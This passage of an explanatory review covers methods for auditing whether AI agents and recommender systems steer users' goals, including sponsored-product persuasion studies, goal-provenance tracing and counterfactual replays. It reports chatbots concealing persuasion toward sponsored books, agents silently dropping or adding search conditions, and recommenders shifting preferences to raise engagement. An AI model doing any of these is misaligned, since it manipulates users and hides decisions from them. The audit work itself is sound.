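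However, a strong recommendation isn't evidence of a sponsor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers that recommended products. Gemini did so in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. The same shopping question may get a firm opinion from one system and a list from another simply because companies designed them differently.

### Whether people kept what they chose

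If the chatbots had pushed people into choosing books they didn't want, those people should have been quick to give the books up. Salvi and colleagues tested this by offering participants a dollar instead of their book. They then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let people decide again.

| Condition | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation | Change in points |
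|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
| Active persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Persuasion with labels | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

Before the explanation, people in the persuasion conditions kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. This is plausible, but the test was weak. Most people in every condition took the dollar, even though the average book cost $7.40, so many of them may not have cared much which book they had chosen. The rates also include people who had picked unsponsored books.

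Learning about the persuasion changed some people's minds. Among people who had kept their book, about 17% in the active persuasion condition switched to the dollar (26 of roughly 152), compared with 8% in the search condition (10 of about 133). People who had seen the warning and labels reacted about as strongly as those who had not, which suggests that they learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. Even after the explanation, the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as the search group.

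These results support a limited defence of steering. The software had chosen the sponsored books at random, so the chatbots were not generally steering readers to better matches, yet the readers seemed no less content with their choices. This may be because many different novels are good enough for the same reader. The result may not apply to hotels, because a room above a bar can be noisy however persuasively the chatbot describes it.

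Advice that changes a request can also leave the user better off, for example when every two-bed room under €150 is full. A change that benefits a sponsor doesn't necessarily harm the user either. In 16 of Li's 40 cases, the sponsored product was the best one for the simulated shopper, and the one-sided question led to it in all 16. An auditor therefore can't judge whether a change was acceptable just from knowing that a sponsor paid or that the user was satisfied.

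## Working out from the transcript who changed the goal

Before an auditor can judge whether an agent steered someone, they have to establish which changes to the request began with the agent. An auditor can work out the origin of each change as follows:

1. Split the opening request and each later version into separate conditions.
2. For each condition that changed, find the turn where the user first asked for or accepted the new version. If only the agent's queries or actions changed, mark the turn where that happened.
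3. Look for the earliest mention of the new content, including synonyms. Search the user's messages, the agent's messages, the results the user saw, the results only the agent saw, and the agent's queries.
4. Assign one of the four origins.

| What the auditor finds | Origin |
|---|---|
| The user accepted something the agent had suggested | Agent-proposed change |
| The agent had not suggested it, but the user had seen results that mentioned it or gave a reason for it | Result-prompted revision |
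| Nothing the user had seen in the session mentioned it or gave a reason for it | Unprompted revision |
| Only the agent's queries or actions changed | Silent change |

When a user withdraws a condition, there may be no new content to look for, so the auditor can look for earlier mentions of the subject instead. For example, if the user says that noise no longer matters, the auditor may find that the agent called the area "lively but charming" two turns earlier.

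Here is the procedure applied to the hotel session, assuming that the listings gave prices and nearby metro stations.

| Change | Where the request changed | Earliest mention | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two beds | The user's message about the sister | The same message | Unprompted revision |
| Short metro ride acceptable | The user's reply to the results | Listings near metro stations | Result-prompted revision |
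| Breakfast and €175 | The user's reply to the recommendation | The recommendation for breakfast, and possibly an earlier listing for the price | Agent-proposed change |
| "Quiet" dropped, "rooftop bar" added | Nowhere | The agent's queries, or a listing it had read | Silent change |

The €175 price shows why the auditor shouldn't rely on the earliest mention alone. If the user had already scrolled past the room in a list, the price first appeared in the listing, but the user agreed to it only when the agent recommended the room. The log should include both turns.

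A silent change by the agent can also lead to a revision by the user. Suppose the agent's altered queries return four hotels with rooftop bars, and the user then says a rooftop bar would be nice. The user never saw the queries, so this is a result-prompted revision, but the auditor should link it to the silent change that produced those results.

### Where search terms come from

In *Interaction in Information Retrieval* (1997), Spink and Saracevic used a first-mention rule to study searches by 40 academics. Each academic wrote down a question and then searched the DIALOG databases with one of four professional intermediaries. The researchers compared the written questions, videotaped conversations and search logs, and credited each of the 593 search terms to the source that mentioned it first, even if other sources repeated it.

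| Source of the term | Share |
|---|---|
| The user's written question | 38% |
| The user, in conversation | 23% |
| A database's thesaurus of standard terms | 19% |
| Items the search had retrieved | 11% |
| The intermediary | 9% |

The intermediaries had more influence than their 9% suggests. They also picked out 42 of the 67 terms that came from retrieved items, but Spink and Saracevic credited those terms to the items. An auditor would make a similar mistake by crediting "breakfast included" to a listing when the agent had chosen to point it out.

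The written questions favoured the users in the count, because any term in them was credited to the user even if the intermediary would have suggested it anyway. Spink and Saracevic acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened without the intermediaries. As in Hider's studies, a new term doesn't necessarily mean a new goal.

*A Term-Based Methodology for Query Reformulation Understanding* (Sloan, Yang and Wang, 2015) automated part of this work, using 1,365 sessions in which people researched assigned topics. Software checked whether the words a person added to a query had appeared in the previous search's result snippets or in the pages the person clicked. Of 2,981 added words, 57.0% had appeared in neither. Another 24.2% had appeared only in the snippets of results the person hadn't clicked, and nearly all the rest were in clicked pages.

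In one session, a person searched for "gun control opinions", clicked a page containing the phrase "US Government Info Guide", and then searched for "gun control us government". The page may well have prompted the new words. In another session, someone changed "depression" to "help someone with depression". The software found "help" in a snippet, but only in a website's menu.

The 57.0% is not an estimate of unprompted revisions, because the software couldn't recognise synonyms and checked only the most recent results. In the gun control session, the person later added the word "current", which was missing from the latest results but had appeared three times in a snippet from the search before that. Some of the other words may have come from the assigned topics. Sloan and colleagues also mention memory and outside context as sources that a log can't capture.

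The choice of rule probably affects the answer too. In the 1997 study, retrieved items supplied 18% of the terms that weren't in the written questions, whereas 43% of the added words in the later study matched recent results. The searchers and systems differed, but so did the rules. Spink and Saracevic credited an item only if nobody had mentioned the term earlier, while Sloan and colleagues counted any match, even for a word the person had used a few queries before.

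### Measuring the AI's share of a goal

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, trace requirements instead of words. Their system, CoTrace, represents a goal as an outcome, such as a day's itinerary in New York, and a set of requirements that someone could check with a yes or no, such as a rest stop after lunch. It works in four stages:

1. A language model divides each message into actions, such as requesting or suggesting. It labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither, and identifies the outcomes that people are working towards.
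2. For each outcome, a model extracts the requirements and notes which actions created, revised or deleted them.
3. Software finds earlier turns that resemble the turn where a requirement began. A model judges whether the actions in those turns influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all.
4. The system adds up each speaker's influence.

For speaker p and requirement r, the total is:

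M(p, r) = Σ I(a → r), summed over all actions a by speaker p

The influence score I is 4 or 5 for a direct influence, 1 to 3 for an indirect one, and 0 for none. Actions in the turn that created the requirement get a 5. The system also calculates separate totals for actions that shape the goal and actions that carry it out.

Suppose CoTrace credits the user's "yes" with creating the breakfast requirement and classifies the agent's suggestion as a strong indirect influence. The user gets 5 points and the agent gets 3, for an agent share of 3/8, or 38%. If the suggestion counts as a direct influence worth 5 points, the share rises to 50%. Either figure may seem low for something the agent thought of. The agent could also get no credit, because a short "yes" may not resemble the recommendation closely enough for the software to select the turn containing it.

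Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI accounted for 11% to 26% of goal shaping, depending on the type of task. It rarely set the overall aim but contributed more to individual requirements, especially in technical work. Similarly, in the hotel session, the user decided to book a hotel and the agent suggested breakfast.

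Users' own requirements often followed something the AI had done. Of 30 user-created requirements that the researchers classified by hand, 18 were responses to a draft, plan or other material from the AI, and three followed an invitation to take the work further. The researchers couldn't confidently classify five of the 30, which is a good reason to let auditors record an origin as undetermined.

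Autonomous agents appeared to shape goals less than chatbots did. In a separate set of real conversations, agents created 5% of the requirements in writing tasks (compared with 33% for chatbots), 6% in data analysis (47%) and 18% in planning (38%). The two sets involved different users and models, but a controlled simulation gave a similar result. When an agent had to send a message before using any tool, the share of requirements it created rose from 24.5% to 42.9%.

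This may be partly because CoTrace counts only requirements that someone states. It can record a requirement when an agent announces "I'll look for rooftop bars", but an agent that silently adds "rooftop bar" to its queries may make the same decision without affecting its score. An auditor who used CoTrace on the messages alone would therefore underestimate the influence of an agent that doesn't state its decisions.

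### What people thought after seeing the analysis

Kim and colleagues also had ten people plan a trip with an AI, rate both sides' contributions from 1 to 5, and rate them again after seeing CoTrace's analysis.

| Contribution | Average change | Average size of change in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| User's goal shaping | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| AI's goal shaping | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| User's execution | −1.8 | 1.8 |
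| AI's execution | +0.5 | 0.5 |

Participants clearly lowered their ratings of how much of the work they had done themselves. Their views on who had shaped the goal moved in both directions, so the study doesn't show that people generally underestimate an AI's influence on what they want. Some may have adjusted their answers to match the scores on the screen.

Nine of the ten participants said the analysis had made them aware of something new, and one said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". But another participant felt that CoTrace had ignored the effort of choosing among the AI's suggestions. The hotel user could object in the same way if they had carefully compared three recommended rooms before choosing the one at €175.

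People who see the same analysis can draw different conclusions from it. Two graduate students used CoTrace to review students' AI use in a course assignment. One would have given a particular student a zero, while the other kept the original mark of 100.

### How far model judges agree

One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output and rated 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels correct. These figures don't account for anything the system missed. Six of the nine faulty influence labels had the wrong author. In some of those cases, the user had stated only a broad goal and the AI had worked out the specific requirements, but the judge credited mainly the user.

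CoTrace normally uses GPT-5.2 as its main judge. The researchers compared its judgements with those of three other models.

| Agreement with GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in the actions linked to matching requirements | 70% | 56% | 28% |
| Correlation between rankings of the user's goal-shaping contribution | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

For the second row, every model started from the requirements GPT-5.2 had extracted. The larger models broadly agreed on which conversations the user had led. They agreed less on where each requirement came from, which an auditor needs to know. Llama 3.1 8B extracted about 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2. It also traced 77% of requirements to something the AI had said, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2.

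Kim and colleagues tested how much such mistakes matter by adding random errors to the judge's output. With an error rate of 30%, the AI's overall share of goal shaping moved by only 0.7 percentage points. This is reassuring for averages over hundreds of conversations, where random errors can cancel out, but it doesn't help an auditor who has a single booking and needs to know who suggested breakfast. Systematic errors, such as those from a judge that usually favours the user, would not cancel out even in these averages.

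An auditor should report where each condition came from rather than give a single figure for the agent's influence, because that figure depends on how the conditions are counted. In the hotel session, two of the six current conditions (33%) came from the agent's suggestions. If a judge counted "three nights" as two conditions, an arrival date and a departure date, the agent's share would fall to 29% even though nothing in the session had changed.

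### Following a chain of turns

CoTrace looks for influences on a requirement. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) starts from something an agent wrote and traces the information behind it. This is difficult because agents restate information. If the agent writes "the €175 room fits your plans", it may be relying on its own earlier summary, which drew on a listing and a message from the user.

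Existing attribution methods score all the earlier turns at once, often using the attention of a language model, which indicates how much the model draws on each earlier word. Tang and colleagues call this flat attribution. It tends to stop at the agent's most recent summary. Tokengeist repeats the search to build a graph in which each turn points to the earlier turns it depends on:

1. Score the earlier turns for the phrase in question and select up to three.
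2. If a selected turn is an agent message, search again for the sources of that message.
3. If it is a tool result, go to the tool call that produced it and look for the source of the call's inputs.
4. If it is a user message or a system instruction, stop.
5. Remove weak links by keeping only those that score at least 85% as high as the strongest link from the same turn.

In one example, an airline's agent told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. Flat attribution pointed to a cancellation confirmation that didn't mention insurance. Tokengeist traced the agent's message back through its earlier eligibility decision to the customer's statement about their health.

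Tang and colleagues tested the method on phrases from two collections of customer-service and assistant conversations. The table shows results using attention scores from Qwen2.5-7B. Source recall is the share of original sources that the method found. Edge F1 measures how accurately it linked the turns, counting both missed and false links.

| Collection and measure | Flat attribution | Tokengeist |
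|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI, source recall | 34.6% | 94.1% |
| ConFETTI, edge F1 | 39.5% | 73.0% |
| TauBench, source recall | 16.0% | 88.5% |
| TauBench, edge F1 | 20.6% | 55.0% |

The gain in finding sources is large, and similar gains appeared with three other models. The links between turns are less reliable, particularly in TauBench, where the chains are longer. An auditor could use Tokengeist to find turns worth reading, then check each link by hand.

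The method needs only the transcript, so an auditor can use an open model to analyse a session with a commercial agent. The scores then describe what in the text influences the open model, which may not be what influenced the original agent.

Tokengeist can help with stale-goal errors. In one conversation, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancelled both. Its mistaken report about the flight came from the first instruction, which the user had already corrected. An auditor who traced a single-bed booking to a message sent before the sister decided to come would have similar evidence.

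Tokengeist is less useful for finding out who changed the goal, because it stops at user messages. If the agent writes "breakfast included, as you asked", Tokengeist could treat the user's "yes" as the original source of the phrase, even though the user was answering the agent. The auditor also has to read what the user was replying to. Omissions are harder to trace this way. An auditor can trace "rooftop bar" from the agent's query to a listing, but if the query drops "quiet", there is no phrase to trace.

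### Recording origins during the session

Auditors could skip much of this reconstruction if agents recorded the origin of each condition during the session. A review by Ram and colleagues found that few systems do. One exception is CoExploreDS, a design tool in which an item's fill shows whether the user or the system wrote it.

Ram and colleagues classify the intent a system acts on as user-authored, system-authored or co-authored, according to who determined it, not who spoke first. An agent can therefore ask a question without shaping the request. It can also shape the request by silently filling in a default, which an origin field that only recorded who spoke first would miss.

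Tannenbaum (2026), in *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations*, proposes a suitable record for sales agents on company websites. After each visitor message, the agent updates its stored state:

sₜ = Update(sₜ₋₁, Δₜ)

Here sₜ₋₁ is the previous state and Δₜ is the information the visitor has just stated explicitly. Each stored value has a reference to the turn that supports it and a note of whether the visitor stated it. Corrections replace old values, unknown details stay unknown, and the agent must not turn a guess into a confirmed preference. This would prevent an agent from recording "likes rooftop bars" as a fact because the visitor once looked at a hotel that had one. The design comes from Javo, a company that makes such agents, and Tannenbaum doesn't test it.

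For an audit, the record would need at least one more field, a reference to the turn that first raised the idea. Without it, the entry for breakfast would look much like the one for two beds, because its supporting turn is the user's explicit "yes". The added reference would show that the agent had suggested breakfast. The record should also keep replaced values, as an edit log does.

### When the first mention is misleading

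Even a complete record shows only the order of events. The user may have wanted breakfast all along and assumed the hotel would include it, or may have begun to want it when the agent mentioned it. The transcript could be identical in both cases, as it was for the two headphone shoppers who wanted different things. "Agent-proposed" still accurately describes what happened in the session, but it doesn't establish that the agent created the wish.

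A reply such as "Yes, I was about to ask" is evidence that the user already wanted the change. The auditor can quote it in the log, though people don't always know where their ideas came from.

The source of an unprompted revision may be outside the log, such as a friend or an earlier session with the same agent. The auditor should search any earlier sessions that are available, but can establish only that the new content was not mentioned earlier in the available record.

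With a result-prompted revision, the auditor may not know what the user read. A log can show that the agent displayed 20 hotels, but the user may have looked at only the first three. Clicks help a little, since in the study by Sloan and colleagues, the words users added matched clicked snippets more closely than unclicked ones. But people can read a snippet without clicking it, and a click doesn't prove that they noticed a particular word.

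An option the agent never showed the user has no first mention in the conversation, so the auditor also has to compare the results the agent received with those it showed. For example, if the agent left out a quiet €140 room near the venue, the user may have accepted the metro ride for that reason.

Model judges can make mistakes even when the transcript contains the evidence, and may accept an agent's false claim that the user asked for something. One precaution is to make the judge quote the exact words behind each origin and have software confirm that they appear in the cited turn. Tang and colleagues ran similar checks on the reference answers that language models had written for their benchmark. In the first set, 18.9% of 3,984 answers had at least one formal defect, such as a quotation that didn't match the cited turn or a link to a later turn. The final set had no formal defects after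 the researchers improved the instructions, collected answers from three more models and selected among them.

A correct quotation can still support the wrong conclusion. Three of the researchers independently rated 100 of the original answers and all gave the same rating to 64, though most disagreements were about how serious a fault was. The models that wrote the later answers agreed with one another more closely, but all came from OpenAI and may share blind spots. An auditor could use judges from different developers, have a person review the changes they disagree about, and mark a change's origin as undetermined if the log isn't enough to determine it.

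## Estimating what the user would have wanted without the system

To find out whether the user would have wanted breakfast without the agent's suggestion, an auditor would need to see the same user with a different agent, or with none. Nobody can run the same session twice with the same person, so the auditor has to estimate what the user would have wanted or chosen without the system's influence. This estimate is called a counterfactual baseline.

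The comparison matters most in recommendation, where people show changes through clicks rather than statements. What a person clicks on can change even if their tastes don't. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models this by adding a bonus to the value of any title the service recommends.

Suppose a viewer would get 5 units of value from a documentary and 4 from a thriller, and a recommendation adds a bonus of 2. If Netflix recommends the thriller, the thriller's total rises to 6, so the viewer watches it despite still liking documentaries more. An auditor who saw only the clicks could mistake this for a new interest in thrillers.

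### Induced and natural preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure changes in the preferences themselves. Its model describes a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as a list of the same length, xₜ. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's value to the user, xₜ · uₜ. At each step, the recommender shows some items and the user picks one. What the user sees can alter their preferences at the next step, and the change that a particular recommender produces is called an induced preference shift.

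A recommender that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to produce such shifts, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. It could completely replace someone's tastes and still get good scores on ordinary engagement measures, as long as the person kept clicking.

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They choose a shift that they are willing to trust, which they call "safe", and measure how far the recommender π departs from it:

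D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ^π − xₜ · uₜ^safe]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks under the recommender, uₜ^π is what the user prefers by then, and uₜ^safe is what they would have preferred after a safe shift. E is the average over the items the user might pick. D is large when the user's choices suit their current preferences much better than those they would have had after a safe shift.

For example, suppose a traveller's list contains two weights, one for quiet and one for nightlife. The weights start at (0.9, 0.1) and are (0.3, 0.7) after weeks of browsing a hotel feed. The traveller then picks a hotel that scores 0.1 for quiet and 0.9 for nightlife. Its value is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 under their current preferences and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 under their old ones. If the old preferences are the safe ones, this choice adds 0.48 to D.

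The first of the paper's two baselines uses the initial preferences in this way, and Carroll and colleagues call it "very crude". It flags every change, including those the recommender did not cause, much as a fixed-reference audit flags the bed for the sister. A recommender optimised for this baseline alone would act to keep people's preferences from changing.

The alternative is to compare induced shifts with natural preference shifts, the changes people would go through without the recommender's influence. Ideally, we would observe how someone's preferences developed if they could see and consider everything in the catalogue. That is impossible, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a recommender that shows random items. People can still change their minds under this baseline, but no algorithm chooses what they see.

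### The simulated results

Carroll and colleagues tested these measures only on simulated users, because researchers can't observe a real person's preferences directly. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that they expected to be easy to satisfy. The researchers deliberately designed the environment so that a recommender could gain engagement by shifting preferences.

They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one trained to maximise engagement over time. They also trained a penalised version of the long-term recommender, which was rewarded for items that suited users' initial and natural preferences as well as their current ones. The last column below gives D, the current score minus the natural score.

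| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | D from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement, but with items its users would have slightly disliked under their natural preferences. The penalty reduced D by 92% and engagement by about 30%.

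D can be negative, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. With the penalised recommender, users' choices suited their initial preferences better than their current ones, so D from the initial preferences was 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. If an auditor averaged D over many users, positive and negative values could cancel out.

These scores used the simulation's true preferences, whereas an auditor would have to estimate preferences from clicks. Carroll and colleagues tried this with a model trained on past choices. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the one that shifted users most. For an unpenalised long-term recommender trained on the model's predictions, the estimated total of the three value scores was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. For the penalised version, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52.

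A recommender may also shift preferences without any incentive to do so. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a recommender that treats people's tastes as fixed, although those tastes move towards whatever it recommends. They found that it can polarise users if it relies heavily on what has worked before and explores little. This mathematical result assumes that recommendations attract people, without testing whether they do.

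### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used real viewing histories to investigate whether YouTube was pushing people towards extreme politics. Some earlier audits had followed recommendations blindly, and others had recorded what real people watched. Neither kind could compare the two paths for the same person. The new experiment worked as follows:

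1. The researchers selected 125 focal users from a panel of US desktop users. Of these, 32 watched almost entirely centrist news and 93 watched varying amounts of far-right content.
2. For each focal user, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that the recommender had the same information about each bot.
3. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three chose 60 videos by rule, taking the top sidebar recommendation, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage.
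4. The researchers scored how partisan the videos were and compared the paths.

They defined the user's preference as the difference between the person's experience and the algorithmic path:

preference = experience − algorithmic path

If the person's videos averaged 0.15 on the partisan scale and the rule-following bot's averaged 0.05, the preference would be 0.10. A positive number means the person watched videos that were, on average, more partisan than those the recommendations alone would have supplied.

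The paths hardly differed for centrist users. For heavy viewers of far-right content, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with clearly more moderate videos than the person had watched, so on average the recommendations moderated what people saw. The same was true after a burst of far-right videos, which suggests that such bursts reflected a change in the viewer's interests rather than an overreaction by the recommender.

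In a second experiment, bots watched far-right videos and then switched to centrist ones. Far-right videos had essentially disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 centrist videos, whether the bot had first watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few after 90. This forgetting time measures something close to a stale-goal error. A lag of 30 videos may be acceptable in a feed, but a traveller who had dropped the requirement to be within walking distance would not want to see 30 more hotels near the venue.

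The subtraction doesn't fully separate the person from the recommender. The focal users had chosen their videos on YouTube with recommendations on the screen, so their "preference" includes any influence those recommendations had. The bots had no opinions for the recommendations to change. The experiment can therefore show that following the recommendations led to more moderate videos, but not whether years of recommendations had changed what people wanted to watch.

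Hosseinmardi and colleagues mention other limits. They ran the bots in early 2023, after YouTube made major changes to its algorithm in 2019, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Later evidence is mixed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a 2024 audit of Twitter's friend recommender whose findings agree with those of the YouTube study. Automated accounts that ignored the recommender built more homogeneous networks than those that used it.

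Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, found amplification instead. They ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, each controlled by a language model playing one of 14 personas. The algorithmic feed showed more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the YouTube result, because the platform was different and the baseline was recent posts from accounts the persona followed, not what a real person went on to choose.

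The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with real users, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had little effect, according to Nature Asia. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that users kept following the accounts they had started to follow while the algorithm was on.

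This finding revises the conclusion that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences, because some of those preferences may come from earlier recommendations. It also means turning a recommender off doesn't restore what the user would have wanted without it. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that earlier experiments, which only switched algorithms off, couldn't show whether exposure had already shaped people's views.

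Audit results can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier bot studies after three years and found significant changes. Small differences in how the bots behaved, such as how often they performed an action, could also affect the results. The 2023 YouTube findings are therefore an unreliable baseline for a session today.

### No baseline is neutral

The choice of baseline can change the size of the estimated effect severalfold. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated that people would watch 16% less if Netflix replaced its recommender with random recommendations, 12% less if it recommended the most popular titles, and 4% less if it used an older personalised algorithm. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, but their model's predictions matched the results of a randomised experiment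 fairly well.

They also compared the chance that someone watches a title Netflix has recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. Existing taste accounted for 51.3% of the difference. Another 41.9% came from targeting, meaning that recommendations had more effect on the people Netflix chose to show them to. Only 6.8% came from the basic effect of showing the title to anyone. However, the model infers taste from past viewing, so the lasting effects of old recommendations may count as taste.

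An auditor of the hotel session would face a similar choice.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The opening request | Everything that changed during the session | Counts the sister's bed as the agent's influence |
| A random list of hotels | The effect of the agent's selection | Random hotels can also change what the user wants |
| The most popular hotels | The effect of tailoring the list to the user | Favours large, well-known hotels |
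| A different agent | The difference between the two agents | Both may steer the user the same way |
| No agent | The full effect of using one | The user would probably rely on a booking site's ranking instead |

A random list is an imperfect baseline because it can also shift preferences. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, random recommendations moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the two recommenders that maximised engagement. If most hotels in a city are noisy, a random list might convince a traveller that finding a quiet one is unrealistic. Auditors should therefore name the baseline whenever they report an effect, and preferably try more than one.

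### Replaying a conversation

An auditor can apply the design of the YouTube experiment to conversation by replaying a session up to a chosen turn, changing only the agent's message, and comparing what the user asks for next. The randomised experiments on sponsored books made a similar comparison with real people, but an auditor who has only a log needs a simulated user to continue the conversation.

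In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) branched chatbot conversations with simulated users who had psychiatric vulnerabilities. They found the first seriously concerning chatbot message in a conversation and made two branches, one with the original message and one with a safer version. A simulated user then continued both. Across 482 branched conversations, the safer message made the chatbot's later replies less concerning, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. An audit of steering would measure the user's requests instead of the chatbot's behaviour.

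The simulated user has to be able to react to changes in the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced single assistant messages with the word "Acknowledged" but kept all the user's recorded messages. Of 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when given the whole task at once, 63.7% had at least one message whose replacement improved the final result. This method suits an audit of drift, since it shows how an agent's earlier messages affect its later work. But as Li and colleagues state, it excludes any effect that works by changing what the user says, and steering works in this way.

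Fixed replies such as "yes" or "that one" may also stop making sense once the agent has asked a different question (*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, 2026). If the auditor removes the recommendation of the €175 room, the hotel user's recorded "yes" no longer answers anything.

For the hotel session, a replay could work like this:

1. Restore the conversation, the listings and the agent's version as they were just before the recommendation.
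2. Write a neutral alternative that lists all the suitable rooms in the same level of detail, including any at €150 or less.
3. Give a simulated user only what the real user had said by then, so that the later agreement doesn't influence its answers.
4. Continue from each message many times and record whether the user keeps the €150 limit.

The original message needs fresh runs as well. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent failures, calls this a paired placebo and calculates the effect as follows:

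effect = average of Y after the new message − average of Y after the original message

Here Y is 1 if the run has the outcome in question and 0 otherwise. Without the placebo, the auditor could mistake random variation for an effect of the message. Setting a model's randomness to zero may not prevent this. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used unchanged control replays because its model could give different answers to the same prompt even at that setting.

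Suppose the user keeps the €150 limit in 14 of 20 runs after the neutral message and 4 of 20 after the recommendation. The effect is 70% − 20% = 50 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±27 points. The five runs per message that *ReplayRCA* uses would give a much rougher estimate.

To investigate a revision prompted by the results, the auditor can change the results instead of the message. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results and reruns the search from that point. The auditor could similarly remove the listings near metro stations and test whether the simulated user still offers to take the metro.

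### Whether simulated users react like people

The accuracy of a replay depends on how closely its simulated user resembles a real one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. A simulated hotel user might therefore accept the €175 room more readily than a real user would, which would exaggerate the agent's influence.

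*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. It also found that simulated users were worse stand-ins for some groups, especially speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) offers a more relevant test of simulated users than general resemblance to people. In the study, 897 people shopped for clothes with either a helpful recommender or a deliberately bad one. The test, called counterfactual validation, checks whether simulated users react to the difference as those people did. Simulators that drew on data from real conversations adapted more realistically than one that relied only on a prompt, but none fully matched people's behavior. Because the bad recommender was confusing rather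 than persuasive, a simulator could pass this test and still respond unrealistically to a sales pitch.

Simulating less of the conversation may help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) changed single messages in real conversations because fully simulated participants had behaved differently from people. An auditor could similarly change one message and compare only the simulated user's next request, before errors in the simulation build up.

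Some companies could test real users instead of relying on simulation. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) had people browse their own TikTok feeds in two ten-minute sessions, with a small random share of the recommended videos hidden in one of them, so that each person's two sessions could be compared. This works less well for a hotel booking, because someone who has already chosen a room will not approach the second session the same way.

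### Averages and one person's case

Even a perfect experiment gives an average effect, which may hide opposite effects on different people. Morosini and colleagues also varied the age, gender or location that X could see while keeping each persona's behaviour the same. The overall effects were mostly close to zero, but the same change increased some kinds of content for one persona and reduced them for another.

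An average also can't show what caused one user's decision. Suppose the rates in the hotel replay were exact and applied to real people, so that out of 100 similar users, 80 would give up the €150 limit after the recommendation and 30 would after the neutral message. If all 30 were among the 80, the recommendation made the difference for the other 50, or 63% of those who gave up the limit. But up to 20 of the 30 could have kept the limit because of the recommendation, and then it made the difference for 70 of the 80, or 88%. In either case, the actual user could be someone who gave up the limit because of the recommendation or someone who would have given it up anyway, and more runs would not show which.

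Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore designed their method to audit chatbots, not to predict what will happen to individual users. A replay of the hotel session is also better evidence about the agent than about this user. If it shows a large effect, the auditor can report that the recommendation tends to make people give up their price limit. Whether that influence was acceptable is a separate question. The auditor still can't tell whether this user would have paid €175 anyway, unless something the user said settles it.

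## Explicit confirmation points

At a confirmation point, the user sees the current request or action and must approve it before the agent continues. This can give the agent better evidence of what the user wants.

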